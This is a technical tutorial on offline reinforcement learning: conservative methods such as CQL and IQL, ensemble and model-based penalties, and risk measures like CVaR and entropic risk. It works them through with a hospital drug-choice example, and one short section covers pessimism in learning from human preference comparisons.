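Fujimoto, Meger and Precup's 2018 paper introduced batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ), which restricts the maximum in the Bellman equation:

target = r + γ × max over a′ in A(s′) of Q(s′, a′)

In a table, A(s′) is the set of actions recorded in state s′. For continuous states, another network learns to imitate the recorded actions and proposes a few candidates, which the algorithm may adjust slightly. If the imitating network is accurate, the maximum should never include a drug that no similar patient received. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, consider this accuracy especially difficult to achieve when the data come from several sources.

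*A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) does without the imitating network. Its algorithm, TD3+BC, takes an existing method for continuous actions, TD3, and adds one term to the policy's objective:

maximise the average over the records of Q(s, π(s)) − λ(π(s) − a)²

Here a is the recorded action, π(s) is the policy's action, and λ is the penalty weight. The algorithm divides the Q-values by their average size to keep λ comparable across problems (*Improving and Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, 2023). In this notation, the original setting is λ = 0.4. *Towards Human-Level Bimanual Dexterous Manipulation with Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports better results with λ = 5 for a pair of simulated robot hands.

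Squared distance is a crude measure of what the records support. If half the doctors gave a dose of 1 and half a dose of 3, the imitation term pulls the policy towards a dose of 2, which nobody gave.

Implicit Q-learning (IQL) never asks the critic about an unrecorded action at all. It trains a second value, V(s), by minimising

the average over the records of |τ − 1[Q(s, a) < V(s)]| × (Q(s, a) − V(s))²

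where 1[·] is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise, and τ is between 0.5 and 1. It fits Q(s, a) to r + γV(s′). At τ = 0.5, V(s) is the average value of the recorded actions. Higher settings give more weight to actions that did better than V(s), which moves V(s) towards the best recorded action.

For the severely ill patients in the running example, with 1,000 records of the standard drug and two lucky cures on the rescue drug, V is 0.501 at τ = 0.5, 0.51 at 0.9, 0.58 at 0.99 and 0.83 at 0.999. Rare lucky outcomes therefore have little influence on V until τ is very close to 1.

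The policy then imitates the records, weighting each one by exp(k(Q(s, a) − V(s))). With τ = 0.9 and k = 3, the rescue drug's two records get a weight of about 4.4 each, and the policy prescribes that drug to fewer than 1% of these patients.

### Conservative Q-learning

Constraining the policy does not correct the critic's errors. Kumar and colleagues tested this with BEAR, a policy-constraint method from 2019, trained on expert recordings of Hopper, a one-legged robot. They compared the critic's values for recorded actions with its highest value among randomly drawn actions in the same states. The critic rated the top-rated random actions above the expert's, the gap widened during training, and the policy eventually deteriorated.

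Their own method, conservative Q-learning (CQL), changes the critic's loss. Let y(s, a) be the usual Bellman target, computed from the previous round's estimates. Let π_b be the behaviour policy and ν a distribution over actions, usually close to the policy being learned. The critic minimises

λ × (E_ν[Q(s, a)] − E_π_b[Q(s, a)]) + ½ E_data[(Q(s, a) − y(s, a))²]

with all states drawn from the records. The squared term is the ordinary fit to the targets. The term with ν lowers the values of actions the learner currently favours, and the term with π_b raises the values of recorded actions. A simpler loss leaves out the raising term.

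In a finite problem, each Q(s, a) is a separate number, and setting the derivative to zero gives

λν(a|s) − λπ_b(a|s) + π_b(a|s) × (Q(s, a) − y(s, a)) = 0

so the update is

Q(s, a) = y(s, a) − λ(ν(a|s)/π_b(a|s) − 1)

The simpler loss is minimized by Q(s, a) = y(s, a) − λν(a|s)/π_b(a|s). This is never above the target, so with accurate targets every Q-value is at or below the true one (a pointwise lower bound). The full loss does not guarantee this, because it raises the Q-value above the target for any action that is more common in the dataset than under ν.

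A weaker bound survives. When ν is the policy π being evaluated, the average amount subtracted in a state is

λ Σ π(a|s) × (π(a|s)/π_b(a|s) − 1) = λ Σ (π(a|s) − π_b(a|s))²/π_b(a|s)

The right side is never negative, so the policy's estimated value is at most its true value, even though the values of some of its actions may be overestimated. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) identifies the sum as the Pearson chi-squared divergence between the two policies. Kumar and colleagues proved that the bound holds for every policy only if the raising term uses π_b.

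Suppose doctors gave 90% of severely ill patients the standard drug, which has a true value of 0.50, and the other 10% the rescue drug, which has a true value of 0.40. The policy being evaluated gives each drug to half of these patients, and λ is 0.05.

| | Standard drug | Rescue drug | Half-and-half policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| True value | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| Simpler loss | 0.47 | 0.15 | 0.31 |
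| Full loss | 0.52 | 0.20 | 0.36 |

The full loss slightly overestimates the standard drug's value, but it still underestimates the policy's value, though by less than the simpler loss does. Levine and colleagues call the simpler loss too conservative for this reason. In the tabular case, the two losses differ by the same λ at every step, so they rank actions identically when all courses of treatment have the same length. In Kumar and colleagues' experiments with networks, the full loss was clearly better on some data. On medium data for Hopper, where a run ends when the robot falls, its average return was 1,866, compared with 1,028 for the simpler loss.

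Now suppose the rescue drug's patients did unusually well by chance, and its recorded value is 0.70. An unpenalised learner would choose it. With the full loss and λ = 0.05, its estimated value drops to 0.50 and the standard drug's is 0.52, so the ranking is right again. But the half-and-half policy has an estimated value of 0.51, above its true value of 0.45. This policy's recorded value is 0.15 too high and the divergence is 1.78, so λ must be at least 0.15/1.78 = 0.084 for the estimate to be a lower bound.

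In general, the required λ has the form of an error that shrinks as 1/√n, divided by the divergence between the learned policy and the behaviour policy. As the learned policy approaches the behaviour policy, the divergence goes to zero and the required λ grows without limit. CQL therefore does not protect against overestimating the value of the behaviour policy itself.

The penalty also depends on an action's share of the records rather than how many records it has. In the example, the standard drug ranks first whenever λ exceeds 0.045, which is correct if the rescue drug's 0.70 cure rate was luck. But even if data from ten thousand patients had established that the rescue drug cures 70%, it would still rank below the standard drug at the same λ, as long as it made up a tenth of the records. Kumar and colleagues describe a variant that divides the penalty by the count, which solves the problem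 only where counts are available, as in a table.

One choice remains, which is ν. If ν always put all its weight on the current best action, the learner would swing back and forth. Once it preferred the standard drug, the loss would stop lowering the rescue drug and would raise it to 0.75, and the learner would switch again. The usual version of CQL makes ν proportional to exp(Q(s, a)), which turns the penalty into

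λ × (log Σ exp(Q(s, a)) − E_π_b[Q(s, a)])

In the example, this settles at 0.52 for the standard drug and 0.50 for the rescue drug. The exponential weights are almost equal because the values lie between 0 and 1. If the rewards were a hundred times larger, nearly all the weight could fall on one action. The effect of a given λ therefore depends on the units of the reward.

### What a trained network breaks

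The closed-form update assumes that doctors tried every action in every recorded state. With continuous doses, nearly every action in a given state has no records, so the ratio ν/π_b has no finite value for those actions. The update also assumes that the learner can set each Q-value separately. In a network, lowering one Q-value also lowers nearby ones, including some for well-recorded actions.

Kumar and colleagues extended the bound to linear functions, where λ must also be large enough to offset the error of the best linear fit. They also extended it to neural networks, but only for single small training steps and under an approximation that theorists use for extremely wide networks. They left a rigorous analysis of ordinary deep networks to future work.

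Two further assumptions hold only approximately. The policy must change slowly relative to the critic, so its learning rate was set to a tenth of the critic's. The sum inside the logarithm should run over all actions, but for continuous actions it was estimated from ten random actions and ten sampled from the policy.

On three Hopper datasets, CQL's predicted returns were 7 to 43 lower than the actual returns, and those of the simpler loss were 23 to 157 lower. BEAR's predictions were 4 to 1,399 too high. Because these figures are averages over the recorded states, they support the bound on the policy's value for those datasets but cannot rule out overestimates in individual states.

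The theoretical threshold for λ depends on constants that are unknown in practice. λ can be chosen by trial and then held fixed. Kumar and colleagues used λ = 5 for robots, and for Atari games they used λ = 1 with a tenth of the data and λ = 4 with a hundredth. λ can also be adjusted automatically by setting a limit on the difference between log Σ exp(Q) and the average Q-value of the recorded actions. λ then rises when the difference exceeds the limit and falls towards 0 otherwise. On a maze task with a simulated four-legged robot, the success rate was 53% with automatic adjustment and 21% with λ = 5.

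The budget still has to be chosen. Of the three values tested, a budget of 2 pushed λ into the millions in some cases and the Q-values to around minus one million. A budget of 10 let Q-values diverge upwards on some recordings of human demonstrators, where a budget of 5 worked. The budget was chosen by inspecting predicted Q-values, without running the policies. A hospital could follow this procedure, although plausible Q-values do not prove that a policy is good.

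The effect of an action's share of the data also appears in experiments. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* mixed expert recordings with random ones for two robots, and CQL's performance declined as the proportion of random recordings rose. Adding random recordings reduces each expert action's share of the data, which increases the penalty on that action.

### Using the recorded outcomes for longer

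Kim and Oh (2026), in *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, keep CQL's penalty and change the target. An ordinary target uses one recorded reward and then relies on the critic's estimate for the learned policy. Theirs follows the recorded run for several steps:

G_t = r_t + γ × [(1 − w) × Q(s_{t+1}, π(s_{t+1})) + w × G_{t+1}]

The weight w, written λ in the paper, is between 0 and 1. At w = 0 the target is the ordinary one, and as w increases, more of the target comes from what actually happened to the patient. Repeated updates converge to the value of a mixed policy that follows the doctors with probability w at each later step and the learned policy otherwise.

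In the running example, the two lucky cures made the learner value severe illness at 1.0, so it began to prefer the milder first-day drug. The recorded patients with severe illness recovered 50.1% of the time. Mixing in that figure with any weight w above about 0.2 brings the value below 0.9, and the learner prefers the standard drug again. The method still needs the penalty, because mixing does not stop the learner from choosing the rescue drug on the second day.

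Kim and Oh proved that, leaving sampling error aside, the mixed policy does at least as well as the behaviour policy, and that w can reduce its distance from the best policy when the behaviour policy is good. The guarantees concern the mixture, not the learned policy alone. Their average scores are

| Method | 15 walking-robot datasets | 8 robot-hand datasets | 6 maze datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
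| Plain imitation | 49.6 | 11.7 | 20.0 |
| TD3+BC | 67.5 | 14.5 | 27.3 |
| CQL | 67.3 | 11.7 | 50.6 |
| IQL | 68.9 | 14.8 | 63.0 |
| Conservative Peng's Q(λ) | 83.5 | 20.8 | 66.3 |

The three older conservative methods perform almost equally on the walking-robot tasks. Their results differ on the mazes because no single recorded run shows the whole route, so the learner has to join parts of different runs. TD3+BC, which pulls the policy towards each recorded action, does badly there.

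On the Walker2d robot, the new method's scores also varied less than CQL's as λ went from 0.1 to 5, which matters when nobody can test several settings. The new method scored lower than CQL on one of the easier mazes (68.6 versus 84.0), and Kim and Oh warn that long recorded sequences can hurt performance when the recorded behaviour is poor.

### Taking the smallest of several estimates

Another approach trains N critics from different random starting points and uses the lowest:

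target = r + γ × min over i of Q_i(s′, a′)

If the critics' errors are independent and normal with standard deviation σ, the minimum of their estimates is on average 0.56σ below the mean for two critics, 1.54σ for ten and 1.87σ for twenty. The minimum therefore behaves like a lower confidence bound based on the spread of the estimates rather than a count of the data. TD3 uses two critics, and so does TD3+BC, which builds on it.

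Taking the minimum of several critics relies on their errors being independent. Critics with the same design and data can extrapolate in the same wrong direction, and where they agree, the minimum barely lowers the estimate. Kumar and colleagues found that on the medium-replay data for Hopper, the minimum of two critics was too high by 15 million, and the minimum of twenty by about 2,500.

Making the critics differ helps. EDAC (2021) adds a loss term that penalises critics for responding alike to changes in the action. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2026) reports average scores of 76.0 for EDAC and 61.6 for CQL on twelve walking-robot datasets. So the failure that Kumar and colleagues measured comes from using plain ensembles, not from taking a minimum.

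### Subtracting model disagreement from the reward

Model-based methods first learn to predict the next state and reward, then train a policy on simulated experience. A policy trained this way will exploit the model's mistakes. It might, for instance, find a combination of drugs that cures everyone in simulation because no real patient ever received it. MOPO, from 2020, lowers the reward wherever the model is uncertain:

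r̃(s, a) = r̂(s, a) − λu(s, a)

Here r̂ is the predicted reward and u measures uncertainty across an ensemble of models. By the same reasoning as for count-based penalties, the simulated return is a lower bound on the true return if λu(s, a) is at least as large as the effect of the model's error on the return. This condition is not guaranteed to hold for trained networks.

A common choice for u is the standard deviation across models of each model's mean prediction, which measures how much the models disagree. MOPO's original u was the largest spread of outcomes predicted by any one model, so it can also penalise actions whose results vary by chance. This adds a little risk aversion to the pessimism, with no control over how much. Ni and colleagues also report an average of 70.3 for MOPO on the twelve datasets. Methods of this kind usually limit each simulation to a few steps from a recorded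 state, because prediction errors accumulate.

### Methods without explicit penalties

Ni and colleagues question whether penalties are needed. They begin with a choice between two options over 100 rounds. The first option succeeds half the time and appears often in the dataset, while the second was never tried. Their ensemble's predictions differed about ten times as much for the second option, so a learner that penalizes these differences heavily enough always chooses the first.

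Their alternative treats the ensemble as a set of possible worlds and maximises the average return over them, using a policy whose actions depend on what has happened so far. Such a policy can try the second option for a while and then keep the better one. Suppose ten trials are enough to tell which is better. If the second option succeeds 10% of the time, the policy loses about 4 of an expected 50 successes. If it succeeds 90% of the time, the policy gains about 40. This advantage comes from experimenting after deployment, which in a hospital would mean giving patients a treatment that the dataset has no records of.

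The full algorithm, NEUBAY, trains 100 models and picks one for each simulated run. Without penalties, overestimation becomes the main danger, and NEUBAY counters it with very long runs. After H simulated steps, the critic's estimate enters the target with a factor of γᴴ. With γ = 0.99, an overestimate of 100 adds 95 to the target after 5 steps but less than 1 after 500. Runs that long are normally useless because errors accumulate, so NEUBAY stops a run when the models' disagreement exceeds the highest level found on the recorded data. It also normalises the signals inside each model, which keeps predictions from growing explosively.

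When Ni and colleagues stopped simulated runs at the 90th percentile of recorded disagreement instead of the maximum, NEUBAY's average on the walking robots fell from 80.1 to 22.5. So NEUBAY still depends on a measure of where the data are thin, but uses it to decide when to stop a simulated run rather than to lower the reward.

| Datasets | NEUBAY | Best conservative model-based method |
|---|---|---|
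| D4RL walking robots (12) | 80.1 | 83.6 |
| NeoRL walking robots (9) | 64.7 | 73.3 |
| D4RL robot hand (6) | 21.1 | 28.1 |
| D4RL mazes (6) | 28.8 | 64.9 |

NeoRL is a similar collection whose recorded policies vary their actions less. NEUBAY has the highest mean score on 7 of the 33 datasets, and three of those gains are statistically significant. It ranks among the best methods on 5 of 11 low-quality datasets, 5 of 7 medium-quality datasets with moderately wide coverage, and only 3 of 15 medium-quality datasets with narrow coverage. On medium Hopper data, it scores 54.2, while the best rival scores 110.8. Adding a penalty raises NEUBAY's score to 105.8.

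However, penalties did not always help. On the twelve D4RL walking-robot datasets, small penalties left the average score at about 80, and the largest lowered it to 57.4. Ni and colleagues also tuned two settings for each dataset by running the policies in the real simulator, as they say most work on these benchmarks does. The scores of all methods tuned this way therefore depend on testing that offline learning is supposed to do without.

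Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling*, call their method pessimism-free, but they relax conservatism more than they abandon it. The method, PSPO, gives each of ten models a weight proportional to exp(−cF), where F is the average squared gap between the critic's Q-values and the targets that the model implies, and c is a constant. It then draws simulated experience from the models according to these weights. There is no penalty for disagreement, but the policy maximises

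E[Σ γᵗ(r_t − λ × KL(π‖π_b))]

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is another measure of distance from the behaviour policy. This is a policy constraint of the same general kind as TD3+BC's. When Lin and colleagues removed it, scores fell on all 18 of their datasets, by 5% to 24% on most of them, by 68% on random Hopper data and by 79% on expert Walker2d data.

PSPO averages 91.2 on those datasets, compared with 88.2 for the strongest rival and 73.7 for CQL. It loses on all three random datasets and on expert data for HalfCheetah and Walker2d. On expert HalfCheetah data, even CQL scores higher, at 97.3 to PSPO's 93.3. Lin and colleagues report a one-sided p-value of 0.029 for the advantage over the strongest rival, and a two-sided test would give about 0.06.

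The weights favour models that agree with the current critic, so the weighting does not independently check either the models or the critic. For HalfCheetah, the weights concentrate so heavily that the effective number of models is between 1.3 and 2. PSPO's policies score well, but it consistently predicts higher returns than they achieve. Its predictions are therefore not lower bounds, and someone deciding whether to deploy such a policy would need another way to estimate its value.

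### Sensible policies from wrong rewards

An offline algorithm can score well without making good use of the rewards. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) replaced the rewards in standard datasets with zeros, random numbers or the negatives of the true rewards. On many of the datasets, offline algorithms still learned policies that scored well on the true rewards.

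They attribute this to pessimism combined with the way people collect data. Suppose every recorded reward is 0 and a pessimistic learner assigns a value of −1 to anything outside the records. The best it can do is stay within the records for as long as possible. If most recorded runs show a robot walking and end when it falls, the learner keeps walking.

Pessimistic training can still produce good behaviour when the rewards are badly designed, as long as the dataset leaves out most bad behaviour. If a walking robot's dataset covered falling as thoroughly as walking, a learner trained with reversed rewards could learn to fall. Tolerance of bad rewards is useful because rewards are hard to specify, but it also makes benchmark results harder to interpret, since a high score may reflect the choice of dataset more than the objective.

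### Learning from logged preferences

The same problem arises when developers fine-tune language models on comparisons between answers. The prompt is the state, the answer is the action, and the dataset records which of two answers a person preferred. A reward model fitted to these choices can overrate kinds of answer that the comparisons hardly cover. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) proves that, when rewards are linear in known features, choosing the answer with the highest estimated reward can leave a constant loss however many comparisons there are. Subtracting a penalty like the linear one for offline learning makes the loss shrink with more comparisons, provided that they cover good answers.

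Fine-tuning usually limits the KL divergence from the original model, and Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) argue in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* that this is too weak. If a tuned model gives half its answers in a style that the original used once in 100 answers, the KL divergence is 1.6 and the chi-squared divergence, which also appears in CQL, is 24. If the original used the style once in 10,000 answers, the KL divergence rises only to 3.9, while the chi-squared divergence rises to 2,499. Their chi-squared preference optimisation changes one term of a standard training loss, replacing log(π/π_ref) with π/π_ref + log(π/π_ref), where π_ref is the original model. The resulting guarantee requires the data to cover only the policy that the learned policy is compared with. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) apply the idea at inference time.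 Generating N answers and returning the one with the highest estimated reward eventually gives worse results as N grows, because a larger set is more likely to contain a badly overrated answer. Their version with a chi-squared penalty avoids this decline.

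## Measuring the risk of a policy's outcomes

The methods described so far try to maximise the average return, and they are cautious only because data are limited. Even if a hospital had unlimited records and knew exactly how often each policy leads to each outcome, it would still have to decide how much average benefit to give up for fewer disasters.

This question does not arise in the running example, where a patient's return is 1 for recovery and 0 otherwise. The policy with the higher recovery rate is better there, however much the hospital dislikes risk. Risk matters once outcomes come in degrees, so let the return be the number of healthy years a patient has in the decade after treatment, and take two invented policies:

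- the bold policy gives 10 years to 80% of patients, 4 years to 15% and none to 5%
- the steady policy gives 8 years to half of the patients and 6 years to the other half.

### Scoring a distribution of returns

The oldest approach subtracts a multiple of the variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean:

mean − λ × variance

The bold policy has a mean of 8.6 and a variance of 8.44, so with λ = 0.1 it scores 7.76.

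Conditional value at risk (CVaR) at level α is the average return over the worst fraction α of runs. The worst-tenth average in the three-treatment example is CVaR at α = 0.1. For the bold policy, the worst tenth is the 5% of patients with 0 years and another 5% with 4 years, so its CVaR is 2. At α = 1, CVaR is the mean, and as α approaches 0, it approaches the worst possible return. Value at risk is the return at the edge of the worst fraction, which is 4 here and would still be 4 if the patients below the edge fared much worse.

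Entropic risk with parameter β is

−(1/β) log E[exp(−β × return)]

The exponential gives low returns far more weight than high ones. With β = 0.5, the expectation for the bold policy is 0.05 × 1 + 0.15 × 0.135 + 0.8 × 0.0067 = 0.0757, and −2 × log(0.0757) = 5.16. A small β gives roughly the mean minus β/2 times the variance, and a very large β gives nearly the worst return. Papers use different sign conventions for β. Here a positive β means risk aversion, as it does in Bahrami, Mortensen and Talebi (2026), *Provably Efficient Offline Discounted Reinforcement Learning under Recursive Entropic Risk*.

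Spectral risk measures generalise CVaR. They line up the returns from worst to best and take a weighted average:

∫ φ(u) × (return at quantile u) du, for u from 0 to 1

The weights φ(u) are never negative, never increase with u, and integrate to 1. For CVaR, φ is 1/α up to u = α and 0 beyond it. Moghimi and Ku (2025) object in *Risk-sensitive Actor-Critic with Static Spectral Risk Measures* that CVaR therefore ignores everything outside the tail. If the bold policy gave 80% of patients only 5 years instead of 10, its CVaR at 0.1 would still be 2. One remedy is to put half the weight on the mean and half on CVaR. Another is φ(u) = 2(1 − u), which gives the average return of the worse-off of two randomly chosen patients.

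| Measure | Bold | Steady |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | **8.60** | 7.00 |
| Mean − 0.1 × variance | **7.76** | 6.90 |
| Worse-off of two random patients | **7.45** | 6.50 |
| Half mean, half CVaR at 0.1 | 5.30 | **6.50** |
| Entropic risk, β = 0.5 | 5.16 | **6.76** |
| CVaR at 0.1 | 2.00 | **6.00** |

The settings matter as much as the choice of measure. The variance penalty also favours the steady policy once λ exceeds 0.215.

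### How a variance penalty can prefer a worse outcome

Variance counts unusually good results as risk, as well as bad ones, so minimizing it can favor a plan that is never better and sometimes worse. *A Time Consistent Formulation of Risk Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control* (Chow and Pavone, 2015) gives an example in which the first stage costs either 0 or 10, with equal probability. Under one plan, the second stage always costs 10, so the total is 10 or 20. Under the other, the second stage costs 10 if the first cost 10, and 20 if the first cost 0, so the total is always 20 and its variance is zero.

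The second plan never costs less than the first, and half the time it costs 10 more. But the variance of its cost is 0, compared with 25 for the first plan, so a planner who must keep the variance below 25 has to choose the second plan, even though it means deliberately wasting money after a lucky start.

A penalty has the same effect as a limit. If costs count as negative returns and λ = 0.3, the first plan scores −15 − 0.3 × 25 = −22.5, and the second scores −20. A plan that always cost 21 would be worse than the first in every case, yet it would score higher, at −21.

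### Coherence and the worst reweighting

Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, proposed four properties that a measure of risk should have, and called measures with all four coherent. For returns, where higher values are better, the properties are:

- **Monotonicity.** If one policy does at least as well as another in every case, its value is at least as high.
- **Translation invariance.** Adding a fixed amount to every return adds the same amount to the value.
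- **Positive homogeneity.** Doubling every return doubles the value, and likewise for any other positive factor.
- **Superadditivity.** The value of two returns added together is at least the sum of their separate values, so spreading risk is never penalised.

CVaR and the other spectral measures are coherent, but the variance penalty and value at risk are not. The variance penalty violates monotonicity, as the example showed, and value at risk violates superadditivity. For example, suppose two independent projects each pay 1 with probability 92% and 0 otherwise. At level 0.1, each has a value at risk of 1. The chance that at least one fails is about 15%, so the two together also have a value at risk of 1, which is less than the sum of their separate values, 2.

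Entropic risk is monotone but not positively homogeneous, so the degree of risk aversion it applies depends on the units. With β = 0.5, the bold policy is worth 5.16 years. If the hospital counted in half-years and kept the same β, the value would be 5.88 half-years, or 2.94 years.

Every coherent measure can also be written in a second way, known as its dual form:

value = the minimum, over a set of reweighted probabilities, of the expected return

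The set of reweightings depends on the risk measure. For CVaR, it contains every reweighting that multiplies the probability of each outcome by at most 1/α and keeps the total probability at 1. At α = 0.1, the limit is 10. The worst reweighting for the bold policy raises the probability of 0 years from 5% to 50%, sets the probability of 4 years to 50%, and reduces the probability of 10 years to zero. The expected return is then 2, which matches the CVaR computed directly.

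A risk-averse value therefore also guarantees a minimum average outcome under some changes in the environment. If next year's patients are sicker, but no outcome becomes more than ten times as likely as before, the bold policy will still average at least 2 years. When treatment lasts several days, the tenfold limit applies to the probability of each complete course of treatment. If treatment lasts ten days and no daily transition becomes more than 1.25 times as likely, no complete course becomes more than 1.25¹⁰ ≈ 9.3 times as likely, so the guarantee holds.

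CVaR's reweighting affects only events whose probability is above zero, as Godbout and Durand (2025) make explicit in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions in Markov Decision Processes*. If a new strain of bacteria causes a complication that was impossible before, CVaR gives no protection against it.

Entropic risk has a similar form, though it is not coherent. It is the minimum, over all reweightings of the possible outcomes, of the expected return plus a penalty of 1/β times the reweighting's KL divergence from the original probabilities. For the bold policy at β = 0.5, the minimising reweighting gives 66% of patients 0 years. The expected return under this reweighting is 1.78 and the penalty is 3.38, so the entropic risk is 5.16.

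### One formula for several measures

Ben-Tal and Teboulle (2007), in *An Old-New Concept of Convex Risk Measures*, return to a criterion they had introduced in 1986, the optimized certainty equivalent. For a return X, it is

sup over b of { b + E[u(X − b)] }

Here b is a benchmark, and the utility function u scores how far the return lands above or below it. The function u never decreases, and it is concave, so each further year below the benchmark costs at least as much as the one before. Different choices of u give most of the measures above, as Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) set out in *Provably Efficient Risk-Sensitive Offline Reinforcement Learning via Optimized Certainty Equivalents*:

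| Measure | u(t) |
|---|---|
| Mean | t |
| CVaR at level α | −(1/α) × max(−t, 0) |
| Entropic risk | (1 − exp(−βt))/β |
| Truncated mean-variance | t − λt² up to t = 1/(2λ), then constant at 1/(4λ) |

With the CVaR utility, returns above the benchmark b add nothing, and each year of shortfall subtracts 1/α. For the bold policy at α = 0.1, each unit increase in b from 0 to 4 adds 1 to the value and subtracts 10 × 0.05 = 0.5, because only the 5% of patients with 0 years fall short. Above 4, another 15% fall short, and the loss rises to 2 per unit. The best b is therefore 4, which gives a value of 4 − 10 × 0.05 × 4 = 2. For CVaR, the best b is always the value at risk.

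For entropic risk, setting the derivative with respect to b to zero makes the expectation term vanish, so the best b equals the entropic risk.

The last utility corrects a flaw in the variance penalty. Without truncation, t − λt² gives exactly the mean minus λ times the variance, but it starts to fall once t exceeds 1/(2λ), so a better result lowers the score. Truncation keeps u constant from that point on. In Chow and Pavone's example with λ = 0.3, the sensible plan now scores −19.17 and the wasteful one −20. For the bold and steady policies at λ = 0.1, no return is more than 5 years above the mean, so truncation doesn't change their scores.

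### A plan that loses its appeal midway

A course of treatment produces rewards over many days, and there are two ways to apply a risk measure to it. Static risk applies the measure once, to the total return. Dynamic risk applies it again at every step, to the value of what comes next:

- static: ρ(r₀ + r₁ + r₂ + …)
- dynamic: r₀ + ρ(r₁ + ρ(r₂ + …))

where ρ is the risk measure. For the mean, the two are equal. For CVaR they generally differ, and static CVaR has an awkward property called time inconsistency: a plan that is best at the start may no longer look best partway through.

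*Two steps to risk sensitivity* (Gagne and Dayan, 2021) gives a two-step example, retold here with patients. After a first treatment, 90% of patients gain 2 healthy years and 10% relapse. Relapsed patients can take a safe drug, which adds 0 healthy years, or a risky one, which adds 1 year with probability 90% and takes away 2 years with probability 10%. The hospital wants to maximize CVaR at α = 0.1.

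At the start, the worst tenth of patients are exactly the ones who will relapse.

- If they get the safe drug, the worst tenth averages 0.
- If they get the risky drug, the worst tenth averages 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−2) = 0.7.

The best plan is to use the risky drug. Suppose a patient then relapses and the hospital recalculates using the same measure at the same level. The worst tenth of that patient's possible outcomes is a loss of 2 years on the risky drug and 0 on the safe drug, so the hospital abandons its plan.

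Both calculations are correct. The first averages over the worst-off tenth of all patients, and the second over the worst tenth of one patient's possible outcomes. A hospital that commits to the static plan must be willing to give relapsed patients a gamble that each of them would refuse if they used the same measure.

Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (2002), in *Coherent Multiperiod Risk Measurement*, trace the inconsistency to the set of permitted reweightings. Toss a fair coin twice and take CVaR at level 3/4, so that no probability may rise by more than a factor of 4/3. One permitted reweighting rules out two heads, and another rules out two tails. A step-by-step calculation could combine them by keeping the first toss fair, then ruling out a second head after a head and a second tail after a tail. Heads-tails and tails-heads would then each have probability 1/2, twice their original value,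 which static CVaR forbids. A static measure can be computed recursively only if its set also contains all such combinations.

Chow and Pavone cite a proof that the mean and the worst case are the only time-consistent coherent risk measures. Entropic risk is not coherent, but it is also time-consistent when there is no discounting, because the exponential of a sum is a product that can be split into steps. With a discount factor γ, the static version multiplies the risk parameter β by γ at each step. The recursive version of Bahrami and colleagues keeps β fixed, so it is a different objective and remains more risk-averse about later steps.

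### Remembering the budget

Working backwards, as in the Bellman equation, fails for static CVaR because the best action can depend on what the patient has already gained. Adding one number to the state to track this gain solves the problem, because the optimized certainty equivalent lets the hospital fix b and then maximise the ordinary expectation E[u(return − b)].

Call b the budget, and subtract each reward from it as it arrives. At the end, the total return minus the original b equals minus the remaining budget. The pair (s, b) therefore contains everything that matters, and the equations without discounting are

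V(s, b) = max over a of E[V(s′, b − r)]
V(s, b) = u(−b) after the last step

The hospital solves these for each possible starting budget b and chooses the budget with the highest b + V(s₁, b), where s₁ is the first state. With discounting, it also divides the remaining budget by γ at each step. *A Simple Mixture Policy Parameterization for Improving Sample Efficiency of CVaR Optimization* (Luo, Pan and colleagues, 2024) credits this approach for CVaR to Bäuerle and Ott (2011).

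In the relapse example, with a starting budget of 1, patients who gain 2 years exceed the budget and score 0. For a relapsed patient, the safe drug falls short by 1 and scores −10. The risky drug meets the budget 90% of the time and falls short by 3 otherwise, so its score averages −10 × 0.1 × 3 = −3. The total is 1 + 0.1 × (−3) = 0.7, and no other starting budget gives a higher total. The policy keeps its starting budget after a relapse, so it carries out the original plan.

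The budget can also change the decision. If a patient had already gained 0.9 years before relapsing, the remaining budget would be 0.1. The risky drug would score −2.1 and the safe drug −1, so the policy would switch to the safe one. Static CVaR tends to make a policy more cautious after good luck, since there are now gains to lose. Moghimi and Ku consider this an advantage because it limits bad outcomes over the whole course of treatment.

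Adding the budget to the state makes the problem larger. *Risk-averse autonomous systems*, a 2021 survey, notes that algorithms with an enlarged state usually need more computation. If a hospital tracks budgets from 0 to 10 years in steps of 0.1, 1,000 states become 101,000. The extra variable is sometimes unnecessary. *CVaR Deep Optimal Stopping* (2026) covers problems where the only decision is when to stop and the only reward comes at that moment. The budget never changes before then, so an optimal rule needs only the current state and the time.

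### A popular shortcut that fails

A budget can take many values, so some researchers used the dual form to track the CVaR level instead, which lies between 0 and 1. In this form, static CVaR at level α is the average of the next states' CVaRs under the worst reweighting of their probabilities. If the reweighting multiplies a state's probability by ξ, the CVaR from that state onwards is taken at level α × ξ. In the relapse example, the worst reweighting multiplies the probability of relapse by ten, so the level after a relapse is 0.1 × 10 = 1. CVaR at level 1 is the mean, which is higher for the risky drug, so the policy chooses that drug after a relapse, as the original plan requires.

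In 2015, Chow, Tamar and colleagues turned this rule into a method for finding the best policy, and many later algorithms adopted it. *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (Hau, Delage and colleagues, 2023) proved that the method can give the wrong answer no matter how finely it divides the risk levels.

Their counterexample has one decision and uses α = 0.5. A run begins in state 1 or state 2 with equal probability. State 2 always gives a reward of 10. In state 1, the safe action gives a reward of 0, and the risky action gives −50 with probability 40% and 100 with probability 60%.

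With the safe action, every run in the worst half returns 0, so the CVaR is 0. With the risky action, the worst half consists of the 20% of runs that return −50 and another 30% that return 10, for an average of −14. The best achievable CVaR is therefore 0, but the recursive method gives 4.

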